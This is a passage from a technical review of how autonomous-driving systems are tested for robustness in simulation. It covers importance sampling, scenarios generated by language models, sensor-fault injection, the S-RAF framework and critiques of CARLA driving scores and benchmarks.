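Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 natural runs, and the car crashes in a tenth of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 runs. The tester makes the cut-in happen in half of all runs, so each crash is weighted by the cut-in's natural frequency divided by its simulated one, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The raw crash rate is 5%, but the weighted rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. With natural traffic, 1,000 runs would probably have contained no crashes.

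Real traffic has too many variables to choose q by hand. Feng and colleagues trained a network to choose it, rewarding the network for making the estimate more precise. Most vehicles behaved naturally, but selected ones made a dangerous move at selected moments. In 400-meter tests on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the altered traffic. After reweighting, this matched the rate in simulated natural traffic, 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic and 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

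The method fails if the altered traffic leaves out some of the dangers, because a crash that never occurs there adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on real roads. Feng and colleagues observed a related problem when they tried another way of training the network, which produced many more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one remedy, building q from several parts so that it covers each separate group of dangerous scenarios.

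Later work extended the approach from highway segments to whole trips through a town. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues (2026), working with the same simulator, estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware's improvement accounts for less than half of the drop from 2,000 to 1,000, because the human rate used for comparison also rose, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The two results may also share data, since both come from 936 hours of computing.

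Both studies gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so they tested its planning but not its ability to detect them. A car that crashes once every 330 miles hardly needs accelerated testing, because 10,000 natural miles would produce about 30 crashes. Importance sampling is most useful for much safer cars, whose developers rarely let outsiders test them this way.

The whole-trip tests also revealed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a vehicle that had strayed slightly into its way, and then stopped permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

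### Scenarios from language and diffusion models

Language models can both select scenarios and write them. Chandra Shekar and Arab gave a language model descriptions of hazards, such as a child running out between parked cars, and had it write the code to simulate them in CARLA. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% ran without syntax errors, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% contained everything they should. A scenario that runs but doesn't match its description is more dangerous than one that doesn't run, because the car passes the test if the child never steps into the road.

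Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, add a second language model that criticizes each scenario before the simulator runs it. The first model then uses the results to write variations on the most revealing cases or new scenarios. They tested this on a robot navigating around obstacles, so how well it works in traffic is still unclear.

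Do and colleagues argue that scenarios based on a language model's general knowledge of traffic may miss the weaknesses of a particular car. In their method, a program records which parts of the camera image influenced the driving network and how uncertain its decisions were. A model that can interpret images then diagnoses the weakness, and a language model writes scenarios to target it. The researchers retrain the network on these scenarios. An assessor then needs different scenarios to test whether the car has improved.

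Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from recorded traffic movements. A trained model can then start with pure noise and turn it, step by step, into a plausible series of accelerations and turns. CARS generates its opponent's next two seconds of driving this way, before reinforcement learning makes the opponent more aggressive. Xiao and colleagues found that the model had to represent several distinct maneuvers at once. When they restricted it to a single bell curve around one maneuver, the share of avoidable crashes fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and implausible motion rose from 0.04% to 27% of time steps.

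Testers would like to check realism automatically, but language models weren't reliable judges of it in 2025. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on scenarios built to be realistic and on slightly altered copies. GPT-5 judged them correctly 61% of the time, Mistral Small 3.2 74% and Llama 4 Maverick 80%. Newer models may do better, but this test couldn't fully establish that, because all of the scenarios were supposed to be realistic and a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

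### Worst cases and failure rates

Search is the efficient way to look for a single bad case, which is enough to refute robustness under Freiesleben and Grote's definition. But to test a limit on how often something happens, such as NVIDIA's limit on needless hard braking, developers have to sample from natural traffic, with or without reweighting.

A software update can improve one result and worsen the other. Suppose that the old version of a system hits pedestrians in 100 of every million encounters, always at under 10 km/h. The new version does so in only 10, but it also fails to brake at all in one very rare situation, which occurs once in a million encounters and ends in a collision at 50 km/h. (These numbers are invented.)

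| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per million encounters | 100 | 11 |
| Highest impact speed | 10 km/h | 50 km/h |

The new version would score better under sampling, and the old one would score better under a search for the most severe collision. The reverse can also happen if a developer removes the worst case by making the car brake at the slightest uncertainty, and this causes more rear-end collisions in everyday traffic.

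Comparing cars from different companies also raises the problem of fairness. Min and colleagues recommend giving every system the same fixed scenarios, which makes the results repeatable but also lets developers prepare for the test. Liu and colleagues make preparation harder by randomizing the other traffic on every lap. Two cars then meet different situations, but their crash rates are still comparable because both are estimated using the same model of natural traffic. Worst cases have no such common basis, so an assessor could search for failures in each car with the same number of runs, then test every car in all the scenarios that caused failures.

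## Adding sensor faults, bad weather and other disturbances

To test how a car copes with a dirty lens or fog, testers keep the traffic scenario fixed and degrade the car's sensor data. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the possible causes of degraded data into hardware (a cracked lens), environment (rain or glare), calibration (a camera knocked out of line), software (late or lost data) and combinations of these. They also published 94 routines that imitate the symptoms in camera, lidar and radar data. They call all of these problems "faults", although the industry's safety standards treat a broken sensor separately from a working one that can't see through fog.

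### Where a disturbance enters the simulation

A tester can change the simulated world, for example by adding fog to the street. Each sensor then produces its own view of the same fog, and other drivers can slow down for it. The test is only as realistic as the simulator's fog. If the simulator only renders rain visually, the tester also has to make the road slippery, because the tires will otherwise grip as if it were dry, and thin out the lidar data.

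The tester can also change the sensor. Turning a simulated camera by two degrees brings a new strip of street into view, which editing a finished image can't do.

The easiest method is to edit the data after the sensor has produced it. This works on recordings and even on real cars, but each edit affects only one stream of data. If a tester adds fog to the camera images, the lidar data will still be fog-free unless the tester edits that too.

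Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, edited live sensor data this way in a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. Their program had 33 milliseconds to alter each image and 200 milliseconds for each lidar scan. One published snow model took about 35 seconds per scan, so they used simpler ones. These time limits don't apply in a simulator that waits for the client at each step.

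### The formulas

Testers usually model dirt on a lens with a mask M, which has a value between 0 (clean) and 1 (completely hidden) for every pixel. If I is the original image and C is the color of the dirt, the new image is

I′(x, y) = (1 − M(x, y)) × I(x, y) + M(x, y) × C(x, y).

If a pixel has a brightness of 200, the dirt in front of it has a brightness of 40 and the mask value is 0.75, the resulting brightness is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 40 = 80. Raindrops let some light through and bend it, so Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed color C used for dirt with a blend of the original image and random noise in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*.

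Salt-and-pepper noise imitates pixels that fail individually. For a noise level p, each pixel becomes

- black with probability p/2,
- white with probability p/2,
- and otherwise stays as it was, with probability 1 − p.

When p is 0.1, a 704-by-160-pixel image loses about 11,000 of its 113,000 pixels. A distant pedestrian who fills 10 by 20 pixels loses about 20 of those 200 pixels and is still easy to see.

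A lidar measures distances along a fixed set of channels, each pointing at a different vertical angle. To simulate dead channels, the tester deletes every point recorded by the chosen channels. If the channels are one degree apart, a pedestrian 1.7 meters tall and 25 meters away spans 3.9 degrees, so about four channels hit the person. If every second channel fails, only about two do. At 50 meters, the same failure reduces the number from about two to about one.

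Fog, rain and snow remove distant points more often than near ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues keep a point at distance d with probability

P(d) = e^(−αd),

where a larger α means worse weather. With α at 0.02 per meter, 82% of points survive at 10 meters but only 37% at 50 meters. They also add false points close to the car, because snowflakes and droplets reflect the laser.

For position and speed readings, the tester adds a random error with a fixed limit:

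x′ = x + e, with e between −b and b,
v′ = v + u, with u between −c and c.

Some researchers use a bell curve instead. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) does this for errors in GPS position and heading. A bell curve sets no limit on the size of an error. About one reading in 370 is off by more than three standard deviations, which at 20 readings a second happens about every 18 seconds. A claim that a car is robust to position errors "of up to 2 meters" therefore requires a test with bounded errors.

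The effect of such errors depends on how the car uses its readings. In the earlier example, the car is traveling at 50 km/h and is 25 meters from a crossing when a pedestrian steps out. Its readings overstate the distance to the crossing by 2 meters and understate the car's speed by 2 km/h. These errors do no harm if the car brakes as soon as it detects the pedestrian, but if it waits until the last moment that seems safe from its readings, it brakes about a quarter of a second late and reaches the crossing at 26 km/h.

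### How severe, for how long, and starting when

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, measure severity as the average of the mask over the image:

K = 100 × average of M, in percent.

Measuring severity by the share of the image affected makes different disturbances look comparable when they aren't. Salt-and-pepper noise that corrupts each pixel with probability 0.1 has a severity of 10%, and so does a blob of mud covering a tenth of the lens. The noise leaves a distant pedestrian visible, but the mud may hide the person completely.

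Numbered levels are even harder to compare. Possenti and colleagues use four, while Lambertenghi and colleagues use five for cameras and three for lidar, so "level 3" has no common meaning. A higher level isn't always harder. When Lambertenghi and colleagues applied camera disturbances to recorded drives, the steering error rose steadily with severity for only about three-quarters of the disturbances. For simulated lightning, it was highest at a middle level. On the road, they began with the highest level and tried lower ones only if the car failed. The car passed the lightning test at level 5, so they never tested it at the middle level that had produced the largest steering error.

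A tester can reduce this problem by tying each level to something measurable. When α is 0.02, half the lidar points are lost at 35 meters, and an engineer can compare that distance with measurements from a real lidar in fog.

When a fault starts and how long it lasts matter as much as how severe it is. The car at the crossing needs half a second to react and has 0.3 seconds to spare. Suppose its only camera goes black just as the pedestrian steps out. The car still stops in time if the image returns after 0.2 seconds, but if the image returns after 0.4 seconds, the car reaches the crossing at about 15 km/h. A much longer blackout could be harmless if it ended before the pedestrian stepped out, or if it began after the car had started braking and the software kept the brakes on.

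Many experiments don't vary when a disturbance starts or how long it lasts. Tao and colleagues disturbed every frame of every route, which is realistic for mud on a sensor but not for a loose cable, which fails intermittently. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests, simulated snowflakes at all but the lowest level made the steering swing so wildly at the start that the run couldn't begin, so the result doesn't show how the car would react if snow started halfway down the street. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can schedule bursts of consecutive faulty frames, and it labels each frame with the fault.

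### One fault or several

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit has 41 routines for cameras and 27 for lidar, each with four levels. Pairing every camera setting with every lidar setting gives 17,712 combinations. At three minutes each, simulating them all for a single traffic scenario would take 37 days.

Tian and colleagues reduce the number by combining only faults with the same cause, reasoning that unrelated faults rarely happen at once. For example, strong light can overexpose the camera and blind the lidar at the same time. This rule finds the combinations that are most dangerous for a car with several kinds of sensor, because the affected sensors can't make up for each other. But it misses faults that build up over time. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture when damp weather arrives, perhaps weeks after the lens cracked.

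### Is a safe stop a success?

Suppose two cars lose their lidar 40% of the way along a route. One detects the fault and stops safely at the roadside. The other drives on, hits a parked car, and reaches its destination. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction penalty, here 0.6 for the collision.

| Criterion | Car that stops | Car that drives on |
|---|---|---|
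| No collision | Pass | Fail |
| Controlled stop after losing the lidar | Pass | Fail |
| Reaches its destination | Fail | Pass |
| Driving score | 40 | 60 |

An engineer who defines robustness as tolerance of component faults would call the first car robust, because it met the requirement for this fault. EU rules also require a car to stop if a fault prevents it from driving. An engineer who measures robustness by the drop in driving score would prefer the second car.

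How a test scores stopping affects published results. Tian and colleagues count collisions, blocking another road user, and failing to arrive where the undisturbed car did as safety violations. A car that noticed its broken lidar and pulled over would therefore be counted as committing a violation. But if stopping never counted as a violation, a car that stopped at every smudge on a sensor would pass. A fair test would record separately whether the car detected the fault, how long it took to stop, where it stopped, and how often it stopped when nothing was wrong.

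Using several sensors doesn't by itself ensure that faults are detected. Possenti and colleagues note that combining sensor data can hide a fault without identifying which sensor has it. Tao and colleagues' system estimates how unreliable each part of its input is. When disturbances were severe, the estimate rose to at least 3.2 times its normal value for 12 of 13 types, but it hardly changed for a color shift. When a sensor's signal disappeared completely, the system could no longer identify which parts of the data were reliable, and Tao and colleagues recommend adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback plan.

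When simulating a camera fault, the tester has to decide what the camera's status signal will report. If the simulator sends black images while the status remains "healthy", it is testing a hidden failure, which would normally be harder to detect than a camera losing power.

### What closed-loop experiments found

Tao and colleagues tested end-to-end driving systems in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers, running each route three times. They disturbed the camera, the lidar or both with effects such as mud, glare, darkness, motion blur and missing lidar points. The systems differed in how they combined the two sensors. One gives both equal weight. TransFuser, an established design, learns which features to combine. The researchers' own system, VG-SAF, gives less weight to the parts of the data it estimates to be unreliable.

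| Average driving score | Camera disturbed | Lidar disturbed | Both disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With a bad camera, the equal-weight system did worse than a system that had only the bad camera, which scored 18.4, so adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee robustness. The cars also tended to keep driving when they shouldn't have. With both sensors disturbed, TransFuser completed an average of 77% of each route, but infractions reduced its score to 24.5.

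VG-SAF's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so three runs can't firmly establish its lead of 8.5 points with a disturbed lidar, although its lead of 13.7 points with both sensors disturbed is more convincing. Tao and colleagues also trained VG-SAF on the 13 types of disturbance used in the tests, though not on the test routes. They define robustness by comparison with similar systems that lack their new component, so the scores don't show how much worse each system drove than it did on clean data.

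Vision-language-action models take images and text and produce a driving path. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested one called Impromptu-VLA, which receives a front camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds. They replaced the image with random noise, removed it, blurred it or scrambled its parts. They measured the model's errors on recorded drives and its safety in a closed-loop simulator, with 30 runs of each scenario. The model's dependence on images differed between the two tests. Some disturbances barely changed its driving, while others seriously affected safety.

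One reason to distrust the recorded drives is that a model can often predict the car's path from the text without looking at the road, because a car that has gone straight for three seconds usually continues straight. In closed-loop simulation, the model has to respond when another vehicle gets in the way.

Tian and colleagues tested Apollo, whose modular design combines cameras and lidar. They used 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. To make sure the fault caused each violation, they counted a violation only if Apollo handled the same scenario safely without the fault.

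| Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar channels weakened or lost | 60.8 |
| Lidar tilted | 95.0 |

Apollo relied on lidar to locate obstacles, so a tilted lidar gave it the wrong positions, while a tilted camera had little effect. Because a search program adjusted each fault to cause trouble, these figures show how often a damaging version of the fault exists within the permitted range, and shouldn't be read as failure rates. When Tian and colleagues recreated some of the failures with a real car and cardboard obstacles, an average of 60% of those involving a partly covered camera lens recurred, as did 92% of those involving strong light on both sensors.

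### Does poor perception predict poor driving?

Scoring a model on a fixed set of corrupted images takes much less computing than letting it drive in simulation. Such benchmarks can find weaknesses, but a stable score may be misleading. *DriveRX* (2025) reports that the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.5 scored 32.40 on multiple-choice questions about clean driving images. Under 15 kinds of corruption, its score stayed between 31.63 and 32.95, including 32.93 for a camera crash. Because its score did not fall even without a working camera, the model was probably not getting its answers from the images.

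Benchmarks that score a planned path come closer to testing driving. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) replaced all camera images with blanks, which raised its system's average path error on recorded drives from 0.59 to 2.76 meters. The collision rate rose twentyfold, from 0.09% to 1.83%. Even the higher rate is lower than anyone would expect from a car driving blind on the road, because the recorded traffic doesn't react and most of it isn't in the way.

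Path error and collisions can also lead to different conclusions about the same system. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, six models adjusted themselves while processing foggy images. This recovered 57.6% of the accuracy they had lost in fog but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that its adaptation method had slightly larger path errors than its baseline but the best collision results in every weather condition tested.

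The most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who applied the same disturbances to recordings and to the moving car. They tested an end-to-end camera network and a modular lidar system on a 450-meter street at 20 km/h. For the lidar system, they measured the share of objects it still detected. The camera network doesn't output a list of objects, so they measured how much its steering commands differed from those it gave for clean images.

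Settings that caused larger losses on the recordings also tended to cause more failures on the road, but the relationship was only moderate. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rankings match exactly, the correlation was 0.56 for the camera network and 0.40 for the lidar system. None of the five settings that most disturbed the camera network on the recordings was among its five worst on the road, while two of the five were for the lidar system. The correlations are better evidence than these overlaps, because most settings had only one road run and many tied for the worst result.

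In individual cases, the share of detections lost did not predict whether the car could complete the route. One way of thinning out the lidar data removed about 26% of the system's detections, yet the car finished the route at the highest severity. Adding scattered false points removed less than 4%, but the car failed at all three severity levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles briefly disappear from the detections during the drives. Such gaps barely change an average, but a planner may steer the car into one.

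Perception scores are therefore useful for choosing which disturbances to test first, but they can't replace driving tests. Developers shouldn't use the scores to decide which disturbances to leave out, since some that looked harmless on recordings caused crashes.

The experiment also showed that crude disturbances can be useful in training. After training on artificially disturbed images, the camera network completed all 12 runs with real mud, raindrops, low sun or a wet road, while the original network completed one. All the runs took place on the street where both networks had trained, so they provide little evidence about performance on other streets.

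### Deliberate attacks

*Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) groups cyberattacks, unexpected weather and altered sensor data under "adversarial robustness". The argument for grouping them is that they can all expose the same weakness in a network, and that searching for the worst natural disturbance works much like searching for an attack.

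Developers who treat attacks as a security issue, as NVIDIA does, also have good reasons. An assessor can estimate how often fog occurs and weight the results accordingly, but an attacker chooses when to strike and adapts to the defense. The best fix for an attack may also be outside the driving system, such as protecting the connection between the camera and the computer.

Some disturbances can be either natural or deliberate. Glare that blinds the camera and lidar is natural if it comes from the sun and an attack if someone aims a light at the car, although the sensor data may be the same.

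## Turning test runs into a robustness score

After running several cars with and without disturbances, an assessor still has to decide which is most robust. Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024) built a framework for making that decision, *S-RAF*. They argue that developers have different ideas of robustness and so measure it in mismatched ways, which makes driving systems hard to certify. Their software runs a system in the CARLA simulator, disturbs its sensors and surroundings, and combines the results into one number. The paper reports the result for every condition, so a reader can recalculate the ranking with other formulas, which changes the order of the systems.

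### The driving score

S-RAF starts from the driving score, the usual measure in CARLA benchmarks:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × infraction penalty.

The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard*, the rules page of a public competition that uses S-RAF, sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

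These factors are value judgments. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that finishes after running two red lights scores 49. The challenge also multiplies a car's score by as little as 0.70 if it fails to keep up with nearby traffic. A car that slowed down in fog, as CARIAD expects of a robust system, would lose points if the other traffic did not slow down too.

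Because the penalties multiply, a bad driver can score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. Suppose a car hits another vehicle every 2 kilometers on a 10-kilometer route. If it stops after 4 kilometers and two collisions, it scores 40 × 0.36 = 14.4. If it finishes the route with five collisions, it scores 7.8. According to CARLA, teams on its public leaderboard noticed this and ended their runs early on purpose. In March 2025 the leaderboard switched to a linear penalty, and its organizers advise against comparing scores from before and after the change. S-RAF, from 2024, multiplies the penalties, so a disturbance that makes a bad driver stop early could raise the driver's score.

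### How S-RAF combines the runs

Omeiza and colleagues consider a system robust if it sustains its performance under environmental disturbances, measurement noise and data drift, without collisions or traffic violations. This definition covers natural disturbances, component faults and distribution shift, but not deliberate attacks. They also count a system as robust if it handles unforeseen events "gracefully", which could include a safe stop, though a safe stop earns no credit in the driving score.

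They tested three end-to-end systems from successive CARLA challenges: LBC (2020), NEAT (2021) and InterFuser (2022). Each was the highest-scoring entry of its year whose developers had published enough detail for others to run it. All three drove one complicated route with junctions and mixed traffic, from cyclists to trucks. The scoring has four steps:

1. Run the route without disturbances and record the driving score, D.
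2. Run it again under every version of a condition, such as several kinds of weather, and keep only the lowest score, Dⱼ.
3. Divide the two to get the robustness ratio for that condition, sⱼ = Dⱼ / D.
4. Average the lowest scores over all conditions to get the final score.

Since each Dⱼ equals D × sⱼ, the final score is the undisturbed driving score multiplied by the mean robustness ratio. The mean and lowest ratios below come from the ratios Omeiza and colleagues published. "Drift" means traffic that behaves differently from traffic in the training data, as in a chaotic street scene.

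| | LBC | NEAT | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed driving score | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
| Ratio with camera covered | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.932 |
| Ratio with lidar covered | no lidar | no lidar | 0.290 |
| Ratio in bad weather | 0.216 | 0.723 | 0.239 |
| Ratio under drift | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Ratio with camera noise | 0.472 | 0.001 | 0.239 |
| Ratio with lost lidar channels | no lidar | no lidar | 0.804 |
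| Ratio with GPS errors | 0.999 | 0.570 | 0.546 |
| Ratio with motion-sensor errors | 0.693 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ratio with speedometer errors | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.668 |
| Mean ratio | 0.660 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| Lowest ratio | 0.216 | 0.001 | 0.239 |
| S-RAF score | 8.3 | 12.3 | 34.5 |

### Three rankings from the same runs

LBC is the most robust system by mean ratio, followed by InterFuser and NEAT. InterFuser is the most robust by the other two measures, followed by NEAT and then LBC on S-RAF's own score, and by LBC and then NEAT on lowest ratio.

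The mean ratio measures how much of its ability a system keeps under disturbances. LBC kept the largest share, but it had little ability to lose because it drove badly even without disturbances. Omeiza and colleagues note that LBC completed only 28% of the route on average under the test conditions, and conclude that it doesn't seem safe despite its impressive ratios.

S-RAF's score has the opposite weakness, because ordinary driving ability decides the ranking almost entirely. The three systems' mean ratios lie within 5% of one another, whereas InterFuser's undisturbed score is more than four times LBC's. The systems would have ranked in the same order without any disturbances.

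The lowest ratio shows a large drop in performance that an average can hide. NEAT's driving score fell by 99.9% under camera noise, but its mean ratio is almost the same as InterFuser's because errors in its speedometer and motion sensor did not lower its score.

Someone choosing among these three systems should pick InterFuser. In its worst condition it scored about 13.0, slightly more than LBC scored with nothing wrong. An engineer deciding where to add a backup sensor would learn more from the individual ratios. A regulator would need a tolerance, which S-RAF doesn't set. If the mean ratio had to be at least 0.65, only LBC would pass, although it drives the worst of the three. If every ratio had to be at least 0.5, all three would fail.

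### Problems with the test design

InterFuser was tested under nine conditions and the others under seven, because only InterFuser has a lidar that can fail. Without the two lidar conditions, its mean ratio rises from 0.635 to 0.660, level with LBC's. But leaving them out wouldn't be entirely fair either, since real lidars break. An assessor could reduce the problem by disturbing the surroundings instead of single sensors. Fog, for example, would affect whatever sensors each car has.

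The drift condition barely changed any score, probably because it added little difficulty to a route that was already busy. It is unlikely that all three systems were robust to unusual traffic, since they completed between 28% and 52% of the route on average under the tested conditions. Including the drift condition raised every mean ratio, and LBC's rose from 0.603 to 0.660.

The paper's formula for camera noise also contains an error. It turns a pixel black with probability p and white with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so no pixel would keep its original value and the images would be pure static. This is probably a misprint, because the formula also lists a case in which the pixel stays the same. But the paper gives no value for p, so readers can't tell how noisy the images were.

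The most serious weakness is the single route, which gives no way to calculate error bars. CARLA runs can turn out differently even with identical settings. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. If S-RAF had treated the higher score as the undisturbed run and the lower as the disturbed one, the robustness ratio would have been 0.60, even though neither run was disturbed. Thirteen of the 23 ratios in the table are above 0.60, so variation of this size could explain any of those 13. It could not easily explain the lowest ratios, such as NEAT's 0.001, so the finding that camera faults can be devastating is more secure than the ranking.

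Seven of the 23 ratios are exactly 0.999, which is surprisingly uniform for separate runs. The paper doesn't explain why, but either those runs went almost identically or the software capped the ratio just below 1.

Keeping only the lowest run also makes harmless disturbances look harmful. Suppose a car scores 50 or 30 with equal probability, whatever the weather. A single undisturbed run averages 40, but the lowest of three weather runs averages 32.5, because at least one of the three is likely to score 30. The assessor would report that weather lowers the car's score by about a fifth. The apparent drop would be larger for a condition with ten versions.

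### Carbon emissions and the public challenge

S-RAF also estimates the carbon emissions of the driving software by multiplying the energy it uses by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply. Omeiza and colleagues report 0.0133 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for LBC, 0.0206 for NEAT and 0.0341 for InterFuser, and conclude that emissions rise as systems become more robust. This holds when robustness is measured by S-RAF's score, but when it is measured by mean ratio, the most robust system emits the least.

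The amounts are hard to believe. InterFuser's figure comes to 123 kilograms an hour. Even on coal power, which emits roughly 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the computer would have to draw more than 120 kilowatts, over a hundred times as much as a powerful graphics card. Unless the simulation ran extremely slowly, the correct unit is probably grams. If so, the comparison between systems would still hold.

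Few developers publish their systems, so Omeiza and colleagues could test only a few and invited other developers to submit theirs. The CARLA RAI Challenge accepted entries from 2 September to 30 November 2024. In April 2025 its website still listed the date of the results workshop as "TBC", and the organizers appear to have published no entries or results. S-RAF therefore still has only one published experiment. CARLA's main challenge, which tests systems on 10 routes in two kinds of weather with five repetitions, did not run in 2025 either.

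### Scores on newer benchmarks

Researchers continue to compare systems on other CARLA benchmarks, most of which still use the driving score. Scores on long routes used to be so low that they were hard to interpret. The 2024 winner of the main challenge's sensor track scored 6.9 out of 100 (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*). Bench2Drive, now the most widely used benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 meters with one dangerous situation each, so a low score is easier to trace to its cause. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of up to about 2 kilometers, each with several such situations.

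*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called TFv6, and *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes another trained by trial and error in simulation. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true positions of all road users, serves as a reference.

| Driving score | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 73 |
| TFv6 | 95.2 | 62 |
| CLEAR | 86.8 | 39.9 |
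| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 22 (Nguyen and colleagues) or 13 (Shi and colleagues) |

CLEAR and HiP-AD tie on short routes, but CLEAR scores almost six times as much on long ones. Part of this gap arises because penalties multiply. Suppose one car handles 90% of dangerous situations and another 80%, and each failure multiplies the score by 0.6. If both cars always finish the route, they average 96 and 92 on routes with one situation, but 44 and 19 on routes with 20. A small difference on Bench2Drive can therefore be large on a real journey.

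Even TFv6 has trouble in unfamiliar places. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on 20 routes averaging 12.4 kilometers in Town 13, a CARLA town missing from its training data. Its driving score was 3.5. They preferred a normalized score that adjusts the penalty to account for distance, because on long routes the ordinary score may fall as a car drives further. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also describes this problem. TFv6's normalized score was 4.0, compared with 14.7 for a version trained in the town.

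Results on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. Two teams' figures for SimLingo on Longest6 v2 differ by 9 points. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that a system called Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 on Bench2Drive if slow driving lowers the driving score and 73.9 if it is counted separately. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a more basic flaw in Bench2Drive's separate comfort score, which almost exactly tracks how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97.

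Many benchmarks also report a success rate, the share of routes a car completes without an infraction. On Bench2Drive, TFv6 has a driving score of about 95, within 2 points of PDM-Lite's, but its success rate is 86.8%, so it committed an infraction or failed to finish on more than one route in eight. If every successful route scored 100, the failed routes averaged about 64. The two measures can also rank different systems first, as they did in *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks on 228 routes in three kinds of weather.

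### Scoring a car that stops

Neither measure rewards a car for stopping when it should. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars beside a road in CARLA and moved them closer together until they blocked it. They classed the four narrowest gaps as impassable. SimLingo never stopped at these gaps and hit the parked cars in all 12 runs, yet it had the highest average driving score, 52.2. Systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also never stopped, but it averaged 36.1.

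Their alternative is decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes when the way is open + share of stops when it is blocked).

A car that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that always drives on, provided it touches nothing when the way is open. Only a car that can tell the two situations apart scores higher. Bulat and colleagues applied the measure to the parked cars and to left turns across oncoming traffic, where the right decision may be to wait. TFv6 scored 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.68. BridgeDrive scored 0.26, although its average driving score was the fourth-highest.

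This measure also depends on a judgment about what counts as blocked. Bulat and colleagues required a gap of 2.30 meters for a car 1.84 meters wide. They checked whether this mattered by counting a 2.07-meter gap as passable and by varying the safety margin for turns. The top two and bottom two systems kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed order.

The test runs also showed where each car's behavior changed. TFv6 began to attempt the gap when it was about 2.82 meters wide and to pass it cleanly at about 2.84, so it rarely attempted a gap it couldn't pass cleanly. BridgeDrive attempted every gap but passed cleanly only when the gap was at least about 2.90 meters wide. These boundaries are more useful to an engineer than a score because they show when a car needs to become more cautious.

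### How many runs a score needs

A car that passes every test may still fail sometimes. After n independent runs without a failure, the reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to road miles gives the highest failure rate F that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
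| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

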